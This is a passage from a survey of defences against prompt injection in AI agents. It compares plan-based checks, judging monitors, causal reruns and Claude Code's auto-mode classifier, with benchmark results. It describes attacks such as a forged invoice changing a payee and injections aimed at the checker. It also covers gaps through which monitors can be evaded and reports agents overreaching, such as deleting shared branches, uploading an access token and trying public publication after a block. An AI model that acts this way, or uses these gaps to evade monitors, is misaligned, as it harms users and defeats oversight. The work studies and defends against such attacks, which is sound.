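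The invoice can still affect the values. The quarantined model might return the attacker's account number, and the fourth line would then pay it. CaMeL labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL can refuse to send an email because of where its contents came from, even if the agent has permission to send email.

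However, the attacker's account number and the supplier's would have the same label here, since both would come from the invoice. One example rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would stop the agent from paying the attacker, but also from paying any emailed invoice. A more useful policy would ask the user about such payments.

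CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before the first call, using a model checker. This software explores every path through a simplified version of the program. The check can enforce rules about the whole task, for example that the agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and rewrites the program. Because the check uses a simplified version, it can reject some safe programs with loops.

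### Test results

The table shows each system's results from its own tests. Attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and Slack work. InjecAgent and ASB are other collections of injection tests. AgentLure contains tasks in which the agent has to use documents to work out what to do.

| System and source | Agent's model and test | Attack success rate, without and with the check | Effect on ordinary tasks |
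|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, Gong and Deng | DeepSeek-V3.2, InjecAgent | 72.8%, 0% | 1.49% false blocks |
| Full audit, Shavit | GPT-4o, AgentDojo logs | 45.7%, 3.3% | 40% of tasks flagged |
| Audit without ordering rules or checks on local reads, Shavit | GPT-4o, AgentDojo logs | 45.7%, 4.3% at the harmful step | 8.8% of tasks blocked, 25.4% flagged |
| SIEVE, Liang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, AgentDojo, strongest attack | 41.3%, 0.8% | Completion fell from 89.7% to 87.6% |
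| SIEVE, Liang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentLure | 33.1%, 5.9% | Completion fell from 100% to 97.5% |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | Completion roughly maintained |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, ASB | 70.3%, 3.9% | Completion roughly maintained |
| Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 tasks of their own | Not measured | Completed tasks fell from 14.0 to 12.0 on average |

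All the attack success rates in the table come from static attacks, which don't change in response to the defence. The results for PlanGuard, Shavit's audit and Conseca come only from such attacks. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at Progent's updates, including one from an automated method that adapts to its target, and report only marginal increases in attack success. Liang and colleagues gave a language model SIEVE's scoring policy and had it rewrite each AgentLure injection once, which is a much weaker test than allowing hundreds of attempts with feedback. Attack success rose from 5.9% to 7.5%.

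PlanGuard's 0% attack success rate is weak evidence that it catches changed arguments. InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' tasks, so most of its attacks probably call a tool that the user never needed. Gong and Deng did make the agent unusually vulnerable by telling it to obey any command in a tool result, but a version without the verifier, which let through only calls identical to an entry in the reference set, also reached 0%. The verifier cut false blocks from 27% to about 1% in tests of direct harm and from 38% to about 3% in tests of data theft.

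In Shavit's audit, the list of permitted tools alone cut attack success from 45.7% to 10.2%. Adding rules about the order of steps, on top of the list and the argument conditions, cut it by only another 2.2 percentage points and flagged another 7.5% of ordinary tasks. These figures come from replaying old logs, so they don't account for a blocked agent finding another way to carry out the attack. Blocked tasks also count as failed, although a live agent might recover.

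Across four kinds of attack on AgentDojo, the agent completed an average of 86.4% of tasks with SIEVE and 81.7% without it. Under attack on AgentLure, the completion rate was lower with SIEVE (43.8%) than without it (47.5%). A language model played the user whenever SIEVE asked for confirmation.

Progent's figures come from tests that automatically approved every policy expansion, to imitate a careless user. Even so, attack success on AgentDojo was lower than the 2.5% measured with the first policy and no updates. With human review, it fell to 0%. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop attacks that use calls the task itself needs.

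There is much less evidence for Conseca. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested it with a single planted email containing a request to forward messages about security problems. Conseca's rules blocked the forwarding for every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

The main objection to all these systems is that an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do. This isn't a problem in Willison's original example, where the user asks for the action items in Julia's latest email to go on a to-do list. A planner can write those steps without knowing what the items are. But it can't write the steps in advance for "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", which Tsai and Bagdasarian give as a limit of their own system, because the steps themselves are in the email.

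How often this happens depends on the tasks. On AgentDojo, Shavit's plans included every necessary tool for 85% of the ordinary tasks, and only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions. But Liang and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's users typically state which operation they want. They tested IPIGuard, an earlier system that follows a graph written in advance, on AgentLure, where it completed only 42.5% of the ordinary tasks, while the unprotected agent completed all of them.

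*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans contain about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan goes unused.

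On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add an action to the plan but may be able to make the agent take the wrong branch by changing what appears on the screen. Foerster and colleagues also acknowledge that designs like CaMeL work poorly when the untrusted data sets out the steps.

PlanGuard cannot add a tool after the agent has read the manager's email. The planner would have to guess the tools from the request, and step 5 would block any that it missed. Conseca could write broad rules, but in its test, when the user asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, the rules allowed the planted request along with the real ones. Shavit's guardian can approve a tool that the plan left out, but it hasn't been shown the email containing the instruction, so it can only check whether the step is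 plausible.

Progent can ask the user to approve the new permission, which is better because the user learns about it before the agent can use it. But the user still has to know whether the manager really wants the agent to email a particular outsider, and someone who approves every request loses this protection.

SIEVE's second layer can read the email and use what it says to decide whether to allow a call, which helps explain why SIEVE completes so many AgentLure tasks. SIEVE's failures also involve delegated requests. In all 19 successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow an outside document, and the attacker had completely replaced the document's original instructions. In one, a calendar event told the agent to share a budget file with an outsider, and the second layer approved the call because the user had asked the agent to follow the event.

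Even the user might not have noticed the change, because no trusted copy of the original event existed. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system needs independent evidence of what the instructions should be. For the electricity bill, that could be an account number from an earlier payment.

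## How does a check judge an action without a fixed plan?

A plan written in advance can't list steps that the agent learns of only when it reads an email. Some checks therefore use no plan and judge each tool call when the agent proposes it. One method has a second language model judge whether the call serves the user's request. Another runs the agent again with part of its input changed, to find out whether outside data caused the call.

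SIEVE and Shavit's audit use a judging model for calls that their plans don't settle. Most of the systems below have no plan, so their decisions depend heavily on what the judging model is allowed to read.

### Scoring how much a call helps

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued that a check should test whether an instruction serves the user's goals, not whether it looks harmful. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a menu's preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara. The menu's footer contains a planted instruction to give the steps and costs for every other dish too. A filter for harmful content might let this instruction through, even though the user didn't ask about the other dishes.

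Their system, Task Shield, works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the instructions from the user's messages and stores them as a list of goals.
2. It also extracts instructions from everything that follows, including the agent's replies, its tool calls and the results that the tools return.
3. For each of these later instructions e and each user goal tⱼ, the model gives a score c(e, tⱼ) between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to tⱼ.
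4. Task Shield adds up the scores: C(e) = Σⱼ c(e, tⱼ).
5. If the total is 0, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

If the user wants to book a meeting room, looking up which rooms are free scores high, even though it doesn't book one. If the user wants to share the project budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score because the search is reasonable but may fail.

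No score can be negative, so the total is 0 only if every score is 0, and a call that contributes even slightly to one goal will pass. This leniency lets the agent explore, but it also helps an attacker whose call resembles part of the task. If an injection has changed the payee on the electricity bill, the call is still a payment for the bill, and the model could easily score it above 0. Jia and colleagues count an email to the wrong person as misaligned, but in their example the user had named the correct recipient.

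Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the checker. The strongest static attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases without the check and 2.1% with it. The agent also completed more of the users' tasks under attack, 69.8% with the check and 50.1% without it. The researchers ran each task once, on one benchmark and one family of models, and acknowledged that an adaptive attack could mislead the model that extracts and scores the instructions.

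These results are now mostly of historical interest, since prewritten injections failed against the current agent in Shavit's live pilot. Newer systems replace the single score with several separate tests, restrict what the judging model can read, or rerun the agent instead of relying on a judge. Researchers have begun to test some of these systems against adaptive attacks.

### Auditing the agent's reasoning

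*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source safeguards from Meta. One of them, AlignmentCheck, gives a large language model the user's goal and the record of the agent's run so far, and has it look for signs that the agent has started to pursue a different goal. The model considers the whole sequence because a call that looks harmless by itself may not look harmless after the calls that led to it.

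In Meta's tests, AlignmentCheck scanned only the agent's own messages, which contain its reasoning, plans and tool calls. A small separate classifier, PromptGuard 2, scanned the tool results for familiar attack phrasing. An attacker's words therefore reached AlignmentCheck only if the agent repeated them.

The agent's reasoning can reveal an attack, for example if the agent writes that it must now forward the inbox. But it can also mislead the auditor. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised agent can invent a justification for a malicious action after the fact. An agent that has accepted a false correction to an invoice may also sincerely write that it is paying the corrected account, and an auditor that hasn't read the invoice has little reason to object.

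On 600 scenarios that Meta built itself, half of them attacks, AlignmentCheck detected more than 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless runs. When Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed AgentDojo logs from ten models, AlignmentCheck reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding PromptGuard 2 reduced attack success to 1.75%.

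The replay probably overstates how well the check works, because it counted an attack as prevented if AlignmentCheck flagged the run at any point, possibly after the harmful call. In a live system, a warning that arrives after the money has gone is much less useful. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck experimental and say it adds significant delay.

### AgentVisor's three tests

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as untrusted and places a second model, the visor, between the agent and its tools. The visor receives the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned history, which lists the earlier calls with their arguments and a short summary or status for each result. It never receives the raw text of an email or web page.

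A call has to pass three tests in order:

1. **Suitability:** Does the tool fit the role that the system prompt gives the agent? An assistant that pays bills may send money, but an assistant that only summarises email may not, even if it has a payment tool.
2. **Taint:** Does the goal behind the call come from the user's request, or from a step that the request needs? Forwarding the inbox fails this test. So does cancelling the contract.
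3. **Integrity:** Do the arguments match what the user named or what the history established? If the user asked the agent to email Anna, an email to anyone else fails.

In AgentVisor's second test, the visor reads the request and the call and judges whether their goals match. The test is named after a computer security technique that tracks untrusted data through a program, but AgentVisor doesn't track data this way.

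When a call fails, the visor tells the agent which test the call failed and why, what to avoid, and what goal it may still pursue. The agent then writes a new call. In Ying and colleagues' tests under indirect injection, the agent completed 66.7% of users' tasks with this correction, compared with 13.3% when the visor just blocked bad calls.

However, the new call runs without going through the three tests. When Ying and colleagues allowed two or three rounds of correction, attack success stayed at 1.7% and the share of tasks completed rose by less than two percentage points, while three rounds nearly doubled the time taken. Leaving the new call unchecked therefore doesn't seem to have mattered much in their experiments. But an attacker who knew about it could try to make the agent repeat the harmful call on its second attempt.

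AgentVisor cut the success rate of the strongest AgentDojo attack from 45.1% to 0.7% with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, as the visor. The agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks with or without AgentVisor. When the agent was GLM-4.7, a more recent model, the attack success rate fell from 15.2% to 0.9%. The average time for an ordinary task rose from 6.5 to 9.1 seconds.

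Ying and colleagues also removed each test in turn. Indirect injections succeeded 13.3% of the time without the taint test and 8.9% without the integrity test. The suitability test mattered most for attacks by the user.

All the attacks were handwritten. Some included instructions for the visor itself to skip its security check. Ying and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but no attacker revised them over many attempts.

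### Where each argument came from

Even if a checker can't read the invoice, it can use the fact that the account number came from an invoice and not from the user. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) relies on this information. For every argument, the agent must report whether the value came from the user's request or a particular earlier tool call, and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these notes before the tool runs.

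The system has no plan for the task, but it does learn from previous runs what the agent normally does. It checks calls that change something or send something out, and lets a call that only retrieves data go ahead. The check has three layers:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as the order of the calls so far and the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. A call below 0.33 runs, and Agent-Sentry blocks a call at 0.66 or above.
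2. For calls in between, software looks up arguments such as recipients and account numbers in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. The call runs if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It sees the request, the call, the origin of each argument, a few earlier calls, and a short excerpt of any untrusted text that supplied an argument.

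One test case shows why an address's origin matters. A user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an injected instruction tells it to email a colleague. Her address is on the list of known values because users ask the agent to email her in other tasks, so a simple list of approved recipients would allow the email. But in this run the address came from an untrusted tool result, so the call goes to the judge, which finds nothing in the user's request about sending email.

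Sequeira and Iqbal generated a large set of tasks and collected records of 5,380 runs. Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the successful attacks, and only 3.1% of its decisions needed the judge. When it had learned only from the generated tasks, it did worse on the original tasks of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, where it blocked 90.9% of the attacks but allowed only 64.4% of the harmless runs.

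The abstract gives a better result for those two benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. That version used handmade rules instead of the classifier, and Sequeira and Iqbal tested the rules on the same runs they had fitted them to, so the result doesn't show how Agent-Sentry would handle new tasks. They justify fitting the rules this way by noting that Progent and CaMeL, the systems they compared it with, also had policies written for the benchmark. When they held back a fifth of the runs at a time for testing, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

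They also tested the judge by itself. With a carefully tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of the harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of the attacks. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. A judge's score in a paper may therefore depend on how carefully its prompt was tuned, and a company that writes its own prompt could get much worse results. Sequeira and Iqbal call relying on a judge alone a brittle design choice.

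Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where each value came from, and the agent may be under the attacker's influence. Software can catch some false reports. For example, if the agent claims to have copied an account number from the user's request, the software can search the request for it. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that such tests reduce the dependence on the agent's reports but don't eliminate it.

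### Rerunning the agent without the request

The other method tests what caused a call, rather than whether the call is reasonable, by changing one possible cause and running the agent again. Suppose the agent proposes to forward the inbox. If the user's request caused the call, it should disappear when the request is removed. If a planted instruction caused it, the call should remain without the request but disappear when the planted text is changed so that it no longer reads as a command.

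*MELON* (2025) describes a system that takes away the request. Alongside the normal run, it carries out a masked run:

1. MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools.
2. It leaves out the agent's earlier actions and combines all the tool results so far into one text. Otherwise the model might simply continue the pattern of earlier calls.
3. The model receives the neutral prompt and the combined text, and MELON stores any tool calls that it makes.
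4. MELON compares the calls in the normal run with the stored ones. A match suggests that the outside data alone was enough to cause the call.

MELON keeps the calls from every masked step because the two runs may make the same call at different steps. If the emails contain an instruction to forward the inbox, the masked run might forward it immediately, while the normal run searches for the invoice first.

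The rerun roughly doubles the work. In tests by He, Zhu and colleagues with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, MELON raised the average input from about 22,800 to 41,800 tokens (the small units of text a model processes) and the average time per task from 14.2 to 29.5 seconds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average time rose from 11.5 to 16.6 seconds.

The reasoning behind MELON fails when a user delegates a task to a document. If the user says to do what the manager's email asks, a masked run that reads the email may make the calls the user wants. Because those calls match the ones in the normal run, MELON would treat them as an attack. MELON can also miss an injection that has no effect without the user's request. In tests by He, Zhu and colleagues, adaptive attacks against MELON succeeded in 82% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

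*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same test. Its CheckTool module shows a tool result to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, CheckTool can reject the text or have a model remove the part that triggered the call. CheckTool runs before the agent reads the text, so it filters outside data and doesn't compare an action with the user's request.

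### Rerunning the agent with weakened data

AttriGuard, the system that He, Zhu and colleagues built, keeps the request and weakens the outside data. They define the "control effect" of the data on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the data as it stands, and p₀(c) is the probability if the data still supplied its facts but could no longer steer the agent. If planted text raises the probability from 1% to 90%, the control effect is about 4.5, using natural logarithms. If the user's request had already made the call 85% likely, a rise to 90% gives an effect of about 0.06.

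Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard substitutes a single rerun, called a shadow run:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and turns commands into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary.
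3. The same agent receives the user's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten results, and proposes its next call.
4. If the shadow run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.
5. If it calls the same tool with the same arguments, the original call runs.
6. If only the arguments differ, another language model decides. It sees the user's request, the original call and the matching calls from the shadow run.

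When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent gets an empty result and a warning to stay on the user's task. Step 3 keeps the earlier actions fixed to prevent the two runs from diverging for harmless reasons, such as searching in a different order.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the comparison, and the real call keeps its original arguments. Rewriting can lose details that the agent needs, such as part of an address. When He, Zhu and colleagues had the agent work from the rewritten text all the time, it completed only 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% for the full system.

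AttriGuard reduced the success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo to 0% with all four models tested. Without it, the strongest of these attacks succeeded 33.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini completed more ordinary tasks with AttriGuard (67.4%) than without it (57.6%), but Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer (54.4%, down from 59.8%). Llama's calls varied more between runs on long travel tasks, so AttriGuard occasionally blocked legitimate ones.

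He, Zhu and colleagues then let an automated attacker rewrite its injections up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. The attacker knew how AttriGuard worked and could see which calls it blocked. It succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Allowing 500 attempts with Gemini produced no further successes. These results are much stronger evidence than a static test would provide, although the sample is small and neither model is among the most capable available today.

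AttriGuard is slower than MELON because it also has to rewrite the tool results and sometimes run the judge. With Gemini, the average task under attack took 32.4 seconds, up from 11.5 without a defence. With Llama, it took 41.2 seconds, up from 14.2. Llama's input doubled to about 45,400 tokens, not counting tokens used by the models that rewrite and judge.

### The changed payee under each method

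Suppose an attacker has added a notice to the electricity invoice claiming that the supplier's account number has changed, and the agent proposes to pay €90 into the attacker's account.

In AgentVisor, the call passes the suitability test because this agent's job includes paying bills. It passes the taint test because the user asked for a payment. The integrity test then has to decide whether the account number is right, but the user never gave one. The visor can only look in the cleaned history, and the result depends on what the summary of the invoice says:

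- If it says only that the agent found a bill for €90, the visor has nothing to compare the number with. It has to accept every account number from an invoice or reject them all.
- If it includes the attacker's number as the payment account, the call matches the history and passes.
- If it mentions both numbers and the notice, the visor has a reason to object, but some of the attacker's message has now reached it.

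AttriGuard compares the same call with the one made in the shadow run. There, the rewritten invoice still contains the supplier's number, and the notice has become a statement that the text gives a new account. If the shadow run pays the supplier's original account, the two calls differ in one argument, and the judge has to decide. The request doesn't show which account is right, but the difference is a warning. If the shadow run also follows the notice, the calls are identical and the money goes to the attacker.

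AttriGuard therefore has an advantage over a judge that sees only a bare summary, because it can detect that something is wrong without knowing the right account number. It loses this advantage if the attacker sends a convincing fake invoice that contains only one account number. Both runs would pay that account, because the invoice contains no instruction to do anything unusual.

We can learn little about this case from AttriGuard's 0%, because He, Zhu and colleagues excluded tasks in which the user explicitly lets outside content fully determine the argument that the attacker wants to change. "Pay the bill from the invoice" seems to be such a task. They also excluded attacks that only change what the agent writes. In total, they left out 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 task-attack pairs. They argue that an agent that follows a document on the user's explicit instructions is doing what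 the user authorised, and that the real problem is whether the document is authentic. That limit is reasonable for a test of what caused an action, but the user still loses money if the invoice is fake.

The cancelled contract produces the opposite pattern. AgentVisor should stop the agent from cancelling, because cancellation is a new goal that the user didn't set. A causal test could easily let it through. In MELON's masked run, the model has no bill to pay and probably doesn't cancel, so there is no match and the call is allowed. In AttriGuard's shadow run, the agent still learns that the price has gone up and may decide to cancel again, which would also allow the call. Both systems test for an outside cause, but here the bad decision is the agent's own. The papers' tests all involve attackers, so they don't show how well any of the systems would prevent overreach.

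### What a checker should be allowed to read

The systems give their checkers very different access to outside data:

| System | What reaches the checker from outside data | Can it compare the account number with the invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, Jia and colleagues | Full tool results | Yes |
| AlignmentCheck, Chennabasappa and colleagues | Only what the agent repeats | Only if the agent quotes the invoice |
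| AgentVisor, Ying and colleagues | Short summaries | Only if the summary includes the number |
| Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and Iqbal | For the judge, excerpts that supplied an argument | Yes, within the excerpt |
| *MELON* | Full tool results, read by the masked run | No, it only compares tool calls |
| AttriGuard, He, Zhu and colleagues | Rewritten results for the shadow run, only call arguments for the judge | Indirectly, through the shadow run |

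Some evidence supports keeping the checker's access narrow. Ying and colleagues compared AgentVisor with a naive version that lacked its isolation, using injections aimed at the checker. The naive version blocked so many legitimate tasks that the agent completed only 54% of them, compared with 87% for AgentVisor. A misled checker can therefore do harm by stopping work as well as by approving an attack. In adaptive tests of AttriGuard, some injections tried and failed to give orders to the model that rewrites the tool results. He, Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to each checking model's narrow job and short input.

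But a checker with narrow access may lack the facts it needs. Agent-Sentry's judge has a little more access. If the excerpt contains the notice about the new account, the judge can see that the account number comes from an instruction to the reader rather than from the ordinary details of the invoice, and it should then block the payment. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this rule won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks like a real one. It could also block a genuine payment, because suppliers sometimes change banks and ask customers to use a new account.

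How much a checker should be allowed to read depends on what it has to decide. It needs only the user's request and the proposed tool call to determine that forwarding the inbox has nothing to do with paying a bill. Letting it read the emails would add risk for little benefit. But if the user told the agent to get an account number from a document, the checker can't verify the number without reading that document, and an attacker may have written the text it relies on.

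The user's record of earlier payments would also help here. Ordinary software could look up the account number and tell the checker only whether the user has paid it before. Agent-Sentry comes close to this with its list of values from earlier legitimate runs. But because email is an untrusted source, Agent-Sentry sends an account number from an emailed invoice to the judge even if the number is on the list, and it doesn't tell the judge whether it is. Including that information would help the judge distinguish the usual supplier from a stranger without showing it any more of the attacker's text. The user would still need to confirm a first payment to a new supplier.

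## How do such checks work in products people use?

Many products leave the intent check to the user. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This should be the best check, since users know best what they want, but it only works if they read the approval requests. There is good evidence that many people stop reading them.

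### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading the prompts. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. The gap suggests that people treat the two kinds of request differently, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

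Users also set up their tools to skip permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Some of these rules covered every command. Many others covered any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as broad, because such a program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

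*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same habits among OpenAI's own staff, who use its programming agent, Codex. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of the agent with its safeguards off.

Anthropic keeps a log of what its agents have done wrong inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents overreached, and a tired person might easily have approved their actions.

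### What auto mode checks

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. It replaces most of the prompts with a second language model, the classifier, which approves or blocks actions before they run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code deals with an action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because the agent could use it to avoid the classifier.
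2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check. Programmers can usually review and undo such edits with version control software.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

Claude Code gives its classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project, but removes the agent's own prose and the tool results. Removing the prose prevents the agent from misleading the classifier, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. An instruction planted in a web page also can't reach the classifier directly, because the tool results are removed.

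Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on cases of overreach when it was given the agent's prose and the tool results as well. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These results are consistent with the evidence from AgentVisor that a checker can do better with less input.

Anthropic accepts that the classifier's narrow view limits what it can check. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The same would be true of the account number on an electricity bill. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

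Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts without showing it more of what the agent reads. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, ordinary software checks whether any exists and reports the result to the classifier. Software also reports whether an upload's destination is public or private.

Two further protections cover gaps in this design. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds planted instructions. The classifier also reviews each task before the agent hands it to another agent. The second agent receives the task as if a user had written it, so an unauthorised task would look authorised from then on.

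### What counts as the user's permission

By default, auto mode's classifier treats only what the user asked for as authorised. An action isn't authorised merely because it helps with the task. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

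A user can clear most blocks by approving the action, but Anthropic requires the approval to be specific. For example, a force push overwrites the history of a branch that other people may be using, so the user has to name the branch, and "You can force-push" isn't enough. The approval covers only that one action unless the user makes clear that it is permanent. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked whatever the user says in the conversation. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

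Users can also set limits on what Claude Code does. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, and the agent can't decide for itself that the review has happened. The classifier reads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule.

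The user's own words carry great weight in practice. *Ajar* (2026) compares several defences for agents. When researchers put the instruction for a risky call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. They had to move the instructions to the system prompt to get decisions about the calls themselves. An intent check is supposed to defer to the user, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it means auto mode offers little protection against a user who asks for something unwise.

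### Two stages and the errors they make

The classifier works in two stages to save time. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before making the final decision.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions, with these results:

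| Test set | What the figure measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage flags for blocking, so it can only turn blocks into approvals. This almost inevitably means fewer false blocks and more misses. The first stage alone would block about one harmless call in twelve, too many for a product meant to run for hours unattended. Adding the second stage lowers this to about one in 250, but raises the number of data thefts that get through from about 18 to 57 in 1,000.

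In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a program) as permission to force-push. The difficulty is deciding which steps a request implies. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

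The 17% is the most relevant of these figures for overreach, but also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do worse on new ones. On the other hand, the tests used Sonnet 4.6, and the classifier now runs on the newer Sonnet 5 by default.

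An independent test produced far worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that had a clear goal but left open how much the agent could affect or how much risk it could take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the ones it should have blocked. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the underlying file instead, with the same effect. Even among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

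Ji and colleagues don't regard their results as contradicting Anthropic's, because they deliberately tested ambiguous requests, while Anthropic measured ordinary work. Their test also predates the changes Anthropic announced in August. Still, people give vague instructions, and the published 17% figure is a poor guide to what happens when they do.

### What happens after a block

When a check blocks an action, the agent continues working after receiving the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer method and not work around the decision. This makes false blocks much less annoying because most require only one retry, although even rare ones add up over a long session. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the upload, and the user was asked what to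 do next.

After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic originally described this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. If no user was present, Claude Code used to end the run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action but lets the agent continue. This is convenient for overnight jobs, but it gives an agent that has gone wrong more chances to find an action the classifier will approve.

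### People and auto mode compared

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared auto mode with people. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with the agent. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

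The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode would have allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Having a person approve every command on top of auto mode would therefore have added very little in this study.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is much clearer evidence of approval fatigue than their high approval rates.

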